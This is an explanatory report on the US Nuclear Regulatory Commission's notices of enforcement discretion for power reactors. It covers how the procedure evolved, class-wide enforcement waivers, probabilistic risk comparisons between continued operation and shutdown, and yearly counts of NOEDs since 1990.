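NRC staff in at least nine roles should take part. The region provides the Regional Administrator or a delegate, the branch chief responsible for the plant, a risk analyst and the plant's senior resident inspector. Headquarters provides two licensing managers, the project manager, another risk analyst and the person responsible for keeping NOED decisions consistent. Technical specialists join if needed. The resident inspector can look at the broken generator and check whether the compensatory measures are in place, while the two analysts assess the risk independently.

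The Regional Administrator decides whether to grant a notice of enforcement discretion (NOED), but may delegate the decision to a deputy or to the head or deputy head of the regional reactor division. Before granting a NOED, the region must get agreement from the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters, normally from its director of reactor licensing. Appendix F predates the 2026 reorganisation of the regions.

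The NRC announces its decision on the call. If it agrees, it must state which requirement it will not enforce and for how long. It must also state that the decision depends on the information the licensee has given. If it refuses, it must state which criteria the licensee did not meet.

The completion time keeps running during this process. If the NRC has not made a decision by 08:00 on Thursday, the operators must begin the required shutdown, although the licensee can continue to argue for discretion.

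The licensee must submit a formal request in writing within two working days of making it, whether the NRC granted or refused it. The NRC then has two working days to reply with a letter that explains the decision, gives the sequence of events and names the main staff involved. It puts the request in its public document system and the letter on its website. If the call in the example took place on Wednesday evening, the generator would be back in service on Thursday night, the written request would be due on Friday and the reply would be due the following Tuesday.

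A problem discussed informally may leave no such record. If the licensee fixes the generator or drops the idea before making a formal request, Appendix F requires no further documentation. In 1995 the NRC had told project managers to write a brief note whenever a licensee considered a NOED but discussion showed it to be inappropriate, so that the agency could enter the case in its NOED database. Without these notes, a count of formal refusals leaves out the requests that NRC staff discouraged.

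The NRC can end a notice of enforcement discretion (NOED) early for any reason, and must do so if later information no longer supports it. The plant's ordinary required actions apply again once a regional director tells the licensee, by telephone or in person, that the NOED has ended. The licensee then has six hours to tell the NRC how it will return to compliance, and the region records the termination in a letter.

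### Severe weather and other natural events

A separate route covers storms, heatwaves and other natural events in which the loss of a plant's electricity could endanger people. A government body or an independent organisation, such as a regional power authority, must first determine that there is an emergency. The NRC then qualitatively weighs the harm from losing the plant's output against the radiological hazard of keeping it running.

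The licensee must cover the usual eight points and also give the name and telephone number of the official who determined that there was an emergency, so that the NRC can check. It must describe the state of the grid, the roads to the plant and the water source that carries away the reactor's heat. The NRC also asks what has been done to relieve the shortage, such as buying power elsewhere or disconnecting industrial customers who have agreed to interruptions. The written request is due within three hours instead of two working days. The NRC staff must promptly inform the Commission, the presidential appointees who head the agency.

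Read literally, the 2023 checklist leaves little room for the balancing that this route is meant to allow, because staff must first confirm that the request meets all eight ordinary points, including the one that limits the added risk to a minimal increase. If a plant's electricity was keeping hospitals open in a heatwave, but running it would add more than a minimal radiological risk, its request would fail on that point before the NRC considered the hospitals.

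### What a NOED does not change

The burden of proof is on the licensee. The NRC does not have to grant a request, however good it is, and its staff must be "clearly satisfied" that public health and safety will not suffer. A single "no" on the checklist means a refusal. By contrast, when NRC inspectors consider whether equipment works at all, they start by presuming that it is operable. A licensee with an ambiguous defect therefore gets the benefit of the doubt only until it declares the equipment inoperable, and not when it later asks for more time.

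The breach also remains a violation. The NRC has only agreed not to act on it for a stated period, and the licensee must still make every report that the regulations require for such a breach.

The NRC can still penalize the licensee for whatever caused the problem. If generator A cracked because mechanics had ignored a maintenance procedure, the NOED covers the 16 extra hours but not the bad maintenance. Under its Enforcement Policy, which the Commission approves, the NRC normally takes action over violations that led to the need for a NOED. After the NRC grants one, the senior resident inspector begins a follow-up inspection. If the inspection finds a violation that is more than minor, the staff need approval from the Office of Enforcement to take no action.

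The NRC has softened one part of this. In 1995 it told staff that if a plant would have had to shut down without the NOED, they should not normally treat the cause as a "non-cited violation", which the NRC records without issuing a formal notice. The 2023 version treats a non-cited violation as one of the ordinary outcomes. The 1995 guidance also excluded the hours covered by the NOED when the NRC judged the impact of a serious underlying violation, so a licensee did not make its position worse by asking for more time.

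### How the guidance changed

The NRC rewrote its guidance in November 1995 after finding inconsistencies in how its staff granted discretion. Two reviews that began in 1994 had found the decisions technically sound but recommended improvements. The new guidance separated two kinds of NOED. Regional offices issued NOEDs for one-off problems that would be over before the NRC could amend the licence. Headquarters issued them for problems that needed an amendment, and these NOEDs lasted until the amendment was ready, normally within four weeks.

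The 1995 procedure did not cover emergencies in which the public needed a plant's electricity. A senior headquarters official decided those cases, after consulting the Commission if there was time. The NRC's *History of Enforcement Policy* lists a January 1999 policy change on NOEDs for natural events. Guidance issued that July (NRC 1999) brought these emergencies into the ordinary procedure and required calls to be recorded. The NRC assured licensees that a valid request would not reflect badly on them unless poor planning or a failure to fix an earlier problem had created the need.

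By February 2005 the regions issued all NOEDs, with the agreement of headquarters, and the numerical risk thresholds were in place. Staff would generally not consider a request if at least 72 hours of the completion time remained when the licensee identified the problem, because an emergency amendment was usually possible in that time.

| | 1995 | 1999 | 2005 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | Region or headquarters | Region or headquarters; headquarters for severe weather | Region, if headquarters agrees | Region, if headquarters agrees |
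| Longest period | 14 days for a regional NOED, except in unusual circumstances | 14 days for a regional NOED | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum, but extra justification beyond five days or 72 hours |
| Licensee's evidence on risk | At least a qualitative assessment | At least a qualitative assessment | Comparison with numerical thresholds, as far as practicable | Comparison with numerical thresholds or a defensible qualitative case |
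| NRC's own risk assessment | "If appropriate and feasible", for natural events | "If appropriate and feasible" | Optional | Required, within reasonable time constraints |
| Follow-up amendment request | Within 48 hours, if needed | Within 48 hours, if needed | Within four working days, unless the NRC agrees otherwise | Discussed on the call, but not a condition |

The changes required stricter analysis of each request but relaxed the follow-up requirements. In 2005 the licensee had to apply for an amendment unless the NRC agreed that it was unnecessary, and the NRC preferred a permanent one so that the same problem would not return. Under the 2023 version, the licensee and the NRC need not agree on whether an amendment should follow. The NRC can only warn that it may refuse another request if the problem recurs.

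The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) moved the procedure from the agency's inspection manual to its Enforcement Manual. The 2023 version keeps much of the wording but raises the NRC's estimate of the work involved in a request from 85 hours to 150. That is a lot of work for a licensee with a day or two to act, and most of it has to be spent on showing that the plant is safe rather than on the repair.

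The Commission approved the latest changes to the Enforcement Policy on 18 November 2025 (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025), and they took effect on 27 February 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) describes them as extending NOEDs to "nonpower production and utilization facilities", a category that includes research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes. The NRC had excluded non-power reactors in 1995 because it could amend their specifications quickly and so expected no need for NOEDs.

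This extension drew little public attention. The NRC (2026) did not mention it in the summary of changes in the notice publishing the revision. Dorman (2024) reported in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* that only three organisations, all from the nuclear industry, had commented on the draft revision as a whole.

The NRC revised its Enforcement Manual to match on 27 July 2026. The *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists updates to the NOED guidance in the main part of the manual, including a clarification for plants in decommissioning, but no change to Appendix F.

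### Waivers for a whole class of plants

The NRC can also decide not to enforce a requirement at many plants at once. It does this by issuing enforcement guidance memoranda to its staff on how to treat a particular kind of violation. Unlike NOEDs, these memoranda can cover violations of regulations.

One such memorandum is *Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations of 10 CFR 50.72* (Pham, 2026), known by its number, EGM 2025-002. Pham issued it on 10 February as acting head of the Office of Enforcement. Under it, the NRC would no longer cite power reactor licensees for breaking five of the rules that require them to notify the agency promptly of certain non-emergency events. One of the five covers events that could have prevented a safety function, which might include the discovery that both diesel generators were out of service. Another covers the automatic start of certain safety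 systems in response to a real signal.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had petitioned the NRC in 2018 to abolish all the non-emergency notifications. In June 2024, NRC staff sent the Commission a proposed rule that would remove some of them. The memorandum gave licensees the benefit of that change before the Commission had finished the rule. Pham cited executive actions to reduce the burden on energy producers, and a draft analysis in which NRC staff had found that the change would save the industry and the agency money without harming safety.

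Licensees did not have to ask for this relief, explain why they could not comply or offer compensatory measures. The waiver covered past and future violations, whereas a licensee cannot obtain a NOED after the violation has happened. Inspectors did not have to document each use, and the NRC assigned no tracking numbers, so nobody can count the violations as they can count NOEDs. The memorandum was to last until 23 November 2026 or until the NRC published new rules removing these requirements, whichever came first.

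Late notification carries less direct risk than running without a generator, because it does not itself disable equipment. But it affects how quickly the NRC learns that equipment has failed. The waiver did not cover the separate written reports that licensees must file under section 50.73.

Some of these memoranda last for years. Writing as a commissioner, Wright noted in *Interim Enforcement Policy for Dispositioning 10 CFR Part 37 Violations* that staff had been using one since 2014 for certain violations involving radioactive material stored at power plants, while work continued on a rule that might resolve the problem. In July 2026 the NRC withdrew a memorandum of "interim" guidance on portable gauges from 2018 because the revised Enforcement Policy now covered them. The same revision of the manual added a memorandum that waives citations for certain violations of fire protection and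 reporting rules involving electrical circuit breakers and similar devices.

David Lochbaum's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* (2013) criticised this kind of tolerance. Lochbaum, then director of the Nuclear Safety Project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that the NRC formally analyses costs and benefits before it adds a requirement, but not before it accepts that plants are breaking an existing one. He compared the second process to a Monty Python sketch, "wink wink, nudge nudge". He named the NOED as the exception, because the NRC demands a structured and reasoned analysis when one reactor is about to break one condition of its licence.

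Lochbaum's main example was fire protection. Forty-seven reactors were moving to newer fire rules, and in Lochbaum's reading they complied with neither the old rules nor the new ones in the meantime. The NRC attributed about half of the core damage risk at operating reactors to accidents that begin with a fire. When the utility Duke asked for two more years to comply, the NRC did analyse the risk. The increase was about four times the limit for a plant with very low total risk and 40 times the limit for a plant with high total risk, and the NRC refused the request.

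The Duke case is good evidence that an analysis can change the decision, though it does not show that the other reactors would have failed the same test. The NRC does not appear to have published a reply to Lochbaum. His criticism applies less to EGM 2025-002, because the staff had analysed the effect of dropping the reporting rules. But that analysis covered the industry as a whole, while under a NOED, analysts would also have to consider what else was broken at the plant that week and whether a storm was coming.

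## What risk calculations show about permitted times and about shutting down

The usual argument for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED) is that operating for a few more hours or days without the equipment adds less risk than shutting down would. Engineers can test this with a probabilistic risk assessment, but many time limits in US licences predate such calculations, and the limits are not always consistent with the results.

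### Where the fixed times came from

According to the NRC, completion times come from engineering judgement, typical repair times and "deterministic considerations" such as the single-failure criterion. Only some are supported by a risk calculation. The agency accepts that the rise in risk during a completion time "may not have been quantitatively defined", and in effect it treats the time limit as defining how much risk is acceptable. The 72 hours allowed for one diesel generator to be out of service, which was in the NRC's model text by 1980, appears to have been set without a risk calculation, because it is a round three days and the same limit appears for equipment of very different importance.

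At Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi, the licence allowed more time for a riskier failure than for a less risky one. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, calculated for the NRC how much each of several failures raised the plant's core damage frequency. Losing one train of standby service water raised it about sevenfold, while losing both of the trains that remove decay heat raised it by a factor of only 1.7. The licence allowed three days to repair the first failure but only eight hours for the second.

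The limits generally allowed less time for multiple failures than for single ones. That rule is sensible when the risk can't be calculated, but counting the remaining trains does not show what else depends on the broken one. At Grand Gulf, each of the two main service water trains cooled a diesel generator and several emergency pumps, so one failure weakened many systems.

In August 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using risk models more widely to complement its older rules. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving licence changes, quotes the policy and describes the method for time limits that followed. The method comes from Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), which the NRC revised again in January 2021.

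A licensee that wants a longer completion time works through three tiers. It first calculates how the change would affect the plant's average risk and the risk during a single equipment outage. The limits for a single outage are consistent with those the industry uses to manage routine maintenance. The licensee then identifies dangerous combinations, such as a generator and the opposite train's pump being out together, and prevents them. Finally, it needs a programme for checking the plant's actual state whenever it takes equipment out of service. A low calculated risk is not enough by itself, because the proposal must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

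### Turning hours into risk

The basic measure is the incremental core damage probability:

**Incremental core damage probability = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − baseline core damage frequency) × time out**

Both frequencies are per year, so the time must be in years. The result is the added probability of severe fuel damage from running the plant without the equipment for that long. A second measure is calculated the same way but uses the frequency of large releases of radioactive material that occur before people nearby can leave.

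An ordinary risk model includes an average allowance for maintenance, because on any given day some other pump might be out of service. For a NOED, the NRC tells licensees to remove that allowance from both frequencies and then account for whatever is actually out of service that week, so that the difference reflects the plant's actual condition. Leaving the average allowance in would make the calculated increase too low.

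Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 1 in 100,000 per year and rises to 1 in 10,000 per year while generator A is out. The increase is 9 in 100,000 per year, or about 2.5 in 10 million per day. The NOED threshold is 5 in 10 million, so the plant reaches it after about two days of extra time.

The ordinary 72 hours would already have added about 7.4 in 10 million, which is more than the threshold. The NOED calculation excludes those hours and covers only the period of discretion, because the NRC accepted their risk when it issued the licence. But the plant in the example could run for five days without the generator and add about 12 in 10 million in total, while the figure in its NOED request was 5 in 10 million.

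Plants that calculate their own completion times use the same formula in reverse, fixing the permitted probability and solving for the time. The licensee calculates one time after which it must take extra precautions and a later one after which it must follow the licence's shutdown requirements. The NRC inspection procedure *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) refers to thresholds "of E-6", or about one in a million, for both. Identical thresholds would make the two times equal, so the threshold for the later time is presumably higher.

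The choice of limit greatly affects the permitted time. In the example, a limit of one in a million would allow about four days. A limit of one in 100,000 would allow about 41 days, but the programme's fixed maximum would reduce that to 30.

### Generic Issue 59

On 12 February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost the pumps that inject water into the reactor at high pressure. The unit's technical specifications required a fairly rapid shutdown. Staff in the NRC's Region II office worried that such a rule could move a normally running plant into a less safe state, possibly one in which it needed the failed equipment. The NRC took up this concern as Generic Issue 59, and its *Technical Specification Requirements for Plant Shutdown* records the analysis.

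The analysts considered a boiling-water reactor that had lost both of its high-pressure backup systems for supplying water, while the normal supply, called feedwater, was still running. The danger was that feedwater would also stop before mechanics had repaired a backup. The comparison therefore depended on whether feedwater was more likely to fail during a shutdown or during a repair at full power.

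For the shutdown, they started from an industry figure of 0.07 feedwater disturbances per reactor per year during startup and shutdown. They assumed 12 shutdowns a year and put the chance of a disturbance at about 0.01 per shutdown. They then assumed that half of these disturbances were drops in flow during shutdown and that half of those drops were complete losses, which gave a probability of 0.0025 for a complete loss of feedwater during a shutdown. For continued operation, they used a rate of 0.58 complete losses a year and a one-day repair, which gave 0.0016.

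Continuing to operate during the repair came out safer than shutting down, with a core damage frequency of 2.2 in a million per year compared with 3.5 in a million. But the result depended on how long the repair took. With continued operation, the frequency was 3.2 in a million for a repair of a day and a half, and 4.3 in a million, worse than shutting down, for a two-day repair. The two options carry equal risk when the repair takes about 1.6 days.

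The one-day result depends on rounding. Dividing 0.07 by 12 gives 0.0058, which the analysts rounded up to 0.01. Without the rounding, the chance of losing feedwater during a shutdown would have been about 0.0015, slightly less than during a day at power, and shutting down would have been marginally safer for a one-day repair too.

The analysts also divided both frequencies by 30, partly because an industry institute had argued that the study their method came from overestimated severe accidents by that factor. This did not change which choice was safer, but it reduced the difference to about 5 in 100 million per year. If each of 134 plants avoided one day of shutdown over its life, at $300,000 a day, the industry would save about $40 million.

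The NRC concluded that the risk was too hard to quantify, assumed that any change would be small, and passed the issue to a project for improving technical specifications. It also relied on a rule, new at the time, that lets licensees depart from their licences in an emergency. In 2011 the agency confirmed that it would not pursue the matter further as a generic safety issue.

One of its arguments is that, however long a plant is allowed to run with this kind of equipment broken, the repair may not be finished in time, and the plant will then have to shut down without that equipment anyway. The NRC also thought there was a clearer case for letting a plant stop at hot shutdown than for letting it stay at power.

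### The Grand Gulf comparison

Mankamo and colleagues used a more detailed method, first used to review time limits at a Finnish plant. Unlike a conventional risk model, it could represent the plant in a temporary state while people attempted a repair, and its return to a safer state if the repair succeeded. This matters during a shutdown because decay heat keeps falling, so operators have more time to recover from a failure on the second day than in the first hour.

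They calculated the risk of each choice as follows:

- **Running on:** the core damage frequency with the equipment out, multiplied by the mean repair time.
- **Shutting down:** for each event that could threaten cooling, the chance that it happens during the shutdown multiplied by the chance that cooling then fails, added up over all the events.

While a plant runs, steam carries the reactor's heat to the turbine and condenser. A broken system for removing decay heat does no immediate harm, because the plant will need it only if something interrupts normal operation before the repair is finished. Mankamo and colleagues estimate that the chance of such an interruption during an average repair is typically less than 1%. If the operators shut the reactor down, they will certainly need to remove decay heat, and they have to change the state of many systems. Risk therefore jumps at the start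 of a shutdown. It then usually declines, with another small peak when the plant restarts.

The table shows results for residual heat removal, which takes heat from the reactor, and standby service water, which carries it away from the plant. The probabilities are per outage, in chances out of 10 million. The NOED threshold on this scale is 5.

| Trains out of service | Core damage frequency compared with normal | Time limit in the licence | Risk of running on | Risk of shutting down at once | Shutting down is safer if the repair takes longer than |
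|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heat removal train | 1.1 times | 3 days | 0.03 | 0.05 | About 2 days |
| Two heat removal trains | 1.7 times | 8 hours | 0.06 | 0.4 | About 6 days |
| One service water train | 7 times | 3 days | 0.2 | 0.6 | About 3 days |
| Two service water trains | 160 times | None | 4.5 | 9.6 | About 3 days |
| All three service water trains | 3,600 times | None | 110 | 330 | About 14 days |

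For an average repair, shutting down was the riskier choice in all five cases, by a factor of about two to seven, but the average repair in these figures lasts only about half a day. The last column is the fairer test, because a plant that asks for a NOED is by definition facing a longer repair. For a single service water train, the break-even point happened to match the existing three-day limit.

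The ratio most strongly favoured continued operation when two heat removal trains were out, although the risks of continuing and of shutting down were both very small. With all three service water trains out, both risks were large. Under the NOED formula, using the same figures, a plant would reach the threshold in a little over half an hour with all three service water trains out, about 13 hours with two out, and about two weeks with one out.

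These failures are rare enough that the choice between shutting down and continuing to operate has a modest effect on the plant's overall safety. When each failure is weighted by its expected frequency, always shutting down would have added about 5% to Grand Gulf's average core damage frequency, and always continuing to operate would have added a little under 2%.

The calculation left out some risks of continued operation and some of shutting down. It covered only accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant's systems or a loss of outside power, so it excluded fires and floods, which may add more risk at full power than during a shutdown. It also left out the greater strain that an accident starting from full power may put on the containment. Both omissions favoured continued operation. Two other gaps favoured shutting down. The model did not include detailed analysis of mistakes specific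 to shutdowns, such as sending cooling water down the wrong path, and it used the rate of grid failures during refuelling outages, which may be lower than the rate while a plant is shutting down.

Mankamo and colleagues concluded that continuing to run had an advantage over shutting down for the service water failures, but not a strong one given the uncertainties. For two or three failed service water trains, they suggested allowing a day to assess the damage. If the staff judged that they could restore a train by the end of the second day, the plant could keep running. If not, it should start shutting down immediately and reach cold shutdown within 12 hours instead of 36.

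Deciding early avoids the worst sequence, in which a plant runs without the equipment for the whole permitted time, fails to finish the repair, and then shuts down without it, taking both risks. A fixed completion time followed by a mandatory shutdown produces this sequence whenever a repair overruns.

They also warned against setting limits only by comparing the two risks. If the licence allowed long times for multiple failures, a licensee about to run out of time on one broken train might have a reason to declare a second one inoperable.

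### Which equipment the claim covers

The argument for continuing to operate applies to systems that a plant needs to shut down and stay cool. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Limiting Conditions for Operation Action Requirements*, Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1995) also limited their conclusion to these systems, finding that when they are degraded, the risk of shutting down may equal or exceed the risk of continuing to operate. In the earlier study, they thought the same might be true of emergency power at both types of reactor, and of auxiliary feedwater and component cooling at pressurised-water reactors. They did not calculate the risks in those cases, so the broken diesel generator is a plausible but unproven example.

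The argument is much weaker for equipment that protects a running plant but plays no part in a shutdown. If a system that normally operates at power, such as the reactor coolant system, goes outside its limits, shutting down moves the plant to a state with much less risk. The argument also fails for long repairs. Shutting down brings a short period of high risk at the start, but continued operation adds risk every day, so its total risk eventually exceeds that of shutting down.

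For a NOED, the relevant figure is the repair time still left at the deadline, because the risk from the days already spent cannot be undone. The Grand Gulf figures show less risk in letting the plant run if one service water train needs 16 more hours of work, but less risk in shutting it down if the work needs four more days. The NRC's general statement that moving between full power and cold shutdown can add risk is therefore reasonable, but it is not enough to decide a particular request.

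### How a calculated completion time works

A risk-informed completion time applies this kind of analysis to the plant's condition at the time. The industry's method is NEI 06-09, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline, and TSTF-505 is the generic licence change that lets plants use it. The NRC approved the guideline in May 2007 and approved its first use, at the South Texas Project, that July.

The plant keeps its fixed completion time, called the front stop, which might be seven days for a cooling pump. If the repair will take longer, the licensee can calculate a new limit from its risk model. The new limit cannot exceed 30 days, called the back stop, however low the calculated risk.

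Unlike a fixed completion time, this limit changes when other equipment in the plant fails or is taken out of service. The licensee must recalculate the limit before taking another pump out for planned maintenance. If something breaks unexpectedly, the licensee must recalculate within 12 hours or within the fixed completion time, whichever is shorter. If a second failure occurs on the tenth day of a 20-day limit, the new limit might be eight days in total. It would already have passed, and the plant would have to begin shutting down.

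The NRC's *Provide Risk Informed Extended Completion Times*, a 2018 draft of the revised TSTF-505, does not allow extensions for actions that the licence requires "immediately", for equipment whose effect on core damage or a large release the model cannot quantify, or for completion times that are already 30 days or more. Licensees must add up the risk of all their extensions over each 52-week period, so that a series of individually acceptable delays does not raise the yearly total too far.

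### The dispute over lost safety functions

The NRC published its approval of TSTF-505 in March 2012 and suspended it on 15 November 2016. While reviewing applications from individual plants, its staff had found that TSTF-505 did not reflect conditions the agency had attached to NEI 06-09 in 2007. The way the industry published NEI 06-09 may have contributed. The approved version included the NRC's evaluation at the front but left the method's text unchanged, so the instructions did not include the conditions readers had to apply.

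The main disagreement was about plants that had lost a whole safety function, for example because both pumps in a two-pump system were broken. The licence typically gives such a plant about an hour before it must start to shut down, but the 2012 version of TSTF-505 let a licensee calculate a longer time. The industry acknowledged in a draft reply, the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*, that most of the NRC's concerns were about such cases. For Westinghouse plants alone, the draft listed more than 40 loss-of-function entries to leave out.

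The industry's position depended on distinguishing a pump that does not work from one that works but does not meet the licence. Suppose tests show that both pumps deliver slightly less water than the safety analysis assumes. Neither is operable under the licence, so the plant has formally lost their safety function. A risk model might still show that either pump could prevent core damage in nearly every accident. NEI 06-09 calls such equipment "PRA functional" and would have let the licensee count it as available.

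The NRC answered that this would need further analysis and controls to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection. The safety analysis sets the required flow with a margin for possible errors in the analysis. A licensee that used the risk model to justify giving up that margin would have less protection if the model were wrong.

The two sides met in December 2016, and the task force proposed to separate the disputed cases from the rest. NRC staff then wrote the revised version themselves, and Cusumano (2018) sent it to the task force for comment in May 2018, in *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*. The task force submitted it in July 2018, and the NRC approved it. Under the revision, a licensee may calculate a longer time only while the remaining equipment can perform the safety function, assuming nothing else fails.

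The NRC's revision makes a special case of the loss of both diesel generators. It classes this as a loss of function, even though the grid could still supply the plant, because the safety analysis assumes that the grid may fail in an accident and the plant would then depend on the generators. The licensee therefore cannot replace the short fixed limit with a calculated time.

This is in some tension with the Grand Gulf results. Continued operation compared best with shutdown for failures such as the loss of every train of a cooling system, yet the NRC refuses to let licensees use risk calculations to extend the time limit for those losses. The refusal is easier to defend on other grounds. The risk can be high whether the reactor keeps running or shuts down, the result depends on the least certain parts of the model, and a longer limit could encourage a licensee to declare a second failure.

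The general exclusion leaves room for approvals at individual plants. The task force reported that the Vogtle plant in Georgia would pursue limited calculated times for loss-of-function conditions through its own application, and the 2026 NRC inspection procedure still includes checks for plants whose specifications contain such times.

### What inspectors found in the models

The NRC added calculated completion times to its routine inspections in December 2017. Under the procedure in force since July 2026, inspectors must examine at least 10 maintenance risk assessments a year at a site with one reactor, 12 at most sites with two and 14 at sites with three. These assessments include ordinary maintenance as well as calculated times. For calculated times, inspectors check that the remaining equipment is operable, that the licensee has removed the average maintenance allowance from the model,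 and that equipment treated as available in the model is actually available.

For two of the yearly samples, inspectors must also check whether the licensee keeps its model up to date, which is a new requirement. The NRC had checked models when it approved their use, but it had no follow-up inspection to confirm that they still matched the plants after years of modifications. A working group visited eight sites that used risk models for various licensed purposes. Because the visits were voluntary, the NRC recorded its findings as potential issues rather than violations.

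The group found that licensees were generally maintaining their models well enough, but that their documentation was thin and they relied too much on what individual engineers knew. Modelling staff usually learned of design changes through a formal process, but often relied on personal contacts for information from operations and maintenance.

Several of the examples concerned the backup equipment that a calculated time depends on. At one site, a modification had connected the drains of rooms containing different auxiliary feedwater pumps. The model did not include the failure of the valves meant to stop a flood spreading between the rooms, so pumps that were separate in the model could have failed together in a flood. At another site, a modelling team had overlooked a valve whose failure could divert water away from a pump.

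A third site had installed two extra diesel generators and assumed that either could supply emergency power alone. However, the control system would connect them only if both were running. If one was broken, operators would have to override the control system during a blackout, which was an unusual procedure. The risk model gave credit for the backup without including the chance that operators would fail to do this.

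One licensee had last updated its equipment data in 2016. It said its staff had been busy introducing calculated completion times and another programme that relied on the same model. It judged that the old data had little effect on core damage frequency, but it had not checked the effect on the completion times.

### What the calculations cannot settle

When one train is broken, the possibility that the other has the same fault, such as a cracked part in both generators, can change the calculated risk more than any other assumption. Suppose that suspecting a shared fault raises the estimated probability of generator B failing tenfold, and that all the extra risk in the earlier example comes from B failing. The extra risk would then reach the NOED threshold in about five hours instead of two days. Engineers often cannot rule out a shared fault until they have taken generator A apart.

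If licensees using calculated times have not finished that investigation when the fixed completion time ends, they can either include the higher chance of a shared failure in the calculation or take additional precautions to protect the other equipment. If they take the precautions, they can keep the original calculated time. The precautions may well reduce the risk, but the calculation does not measure by how much.

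Human error is hard to model for similar reasons. A model can include an operator who forgets a step in a written procedure, if the analysts know the step exists. It is harder to estimate how a tired crew will perform on the third night of a repair, or how likely mechanics are to disconnect the wrong train. The NRC accepts a qualitative case for precautions that a model cannot represent. It also asks licensees to discuss fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds separately.

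The thresholds also look more precise than the estimates behind them. The Generic Issue 59 analysts were willing to divide a core damage frequency by 30. An error of that size would cancel out when analysts compare two choices in the same model, but not when they compare one choice with a fixed limit. It could turn the two days in the earlier example into two months or less than two hours. The NRC refuses to treat its NOED figures as pass-fail limits and keeps a 30-day maximum that no calculation can extend, and this uncertainty is a good reason for both.

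Finally, the company that wants to keep the reactor running usually calculates the risk. For a NOED, the NRC's analysts make their own assessment if time allows. A licensee with an approved programme can set a calculated time without asking the NRC first. Inspectors can compare the licensee's calculation with a separate NRC model of each plant, but the NRC tells them that a result less than a tenth of the threshold may not be worth inspecting, provided that it would stay low even with significant errors. This saves effort where only a very large mistake would matter, but it also lets the licensee's own result influence whether anyone checks it.

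## What the NRC's public lists show: discretion granted and refused since 1990

The NRC granted 89 Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) in 1990 and two in 2025 up to early December. Two public lists cover most of the years between. *Listing of Cases Where Enforcement Discretion Exercised Since January 1, 1990* (Zimmerman, 1994), an internal NRC memorandum, records 313 NOEDs up to mid-March 1994, with the subject of each and the office that granted it. The NRC's web page *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* starts in 2000 and was last updated on 9 December 2025. It gives the plant and the date of the NRC's letter for each NOED, but not the equipment.

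The table leaves out 54 entries from 2002 that did not concern plants.

| Year | Granted by headquarters | Granted by regions | Total granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 45 | 44 | 89 | Not listed |
| 1991 | 38 | 33 | 71 | Not listed |
| 1992 | 24 | 47 | 71 | Not listed |
| 1993 | 28 | 33 | 61 | Not listed |
| 1994, to 20 June | About 8 | About 27 | About 35 | Not listed |
| Rest of 1994 to 1998 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
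| 1999 | Probably 9 or more | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2000 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| 2001 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| 2002 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 2003 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| 2004 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2005 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2006 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2007 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2008 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2009 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2013 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
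| 2014 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025, to 9 December | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The 1994 figures combine two sources. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NOED Compliance Review* (1994) counted 84 NOEDs from 17 March 1993 to 20 June 1994. Zimmerman lists 70 of them by mid-March 1994. If both counted the same way, the NRC granted about 14 more in the following three months.

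The only indication for 1999 is a letter numbered 99-6-010, which the NRC sent to the Cooper plant in Nebraska on 4 January 2000. The regions use 1 to 4 as the middle digit, so the 6 probably stands for headquarters, and this would have been its tenth NOED in the 1999 series. The split between headquarters and regions for 2000 to 2004 rests on the same reading of the numbers. From 2005 the procedure gave every decision to the regions.

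NOEDs averaged 73 a year from 1990 to 1993, about 15 from 2000 to 2003, and about three since then. In 1990 there were roughly four for every five reactors. At the average rate since 2015, a reactor would receive one about every 40 years.

### What counts as an entry

The 54 missing entries from 2002 are all for named individuals at the Dresden plant in Illinois. The NRC sent 47 of the letters on 10 July and the other seven a week later. The list does not include the reason, but the NRC licenses individual reactor operators as well as plants, so these people were presumably operators who had not met some condition of their own licences. The NRC now describes NOEDs as a way to handle unexpected, temporary departures from a plant's technical specifications or other licence conditions, which would exclude this use. Including the Dresden letters would give 2002 a total of 66 entries, more than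 1993, and the fall would seem to have reversed.

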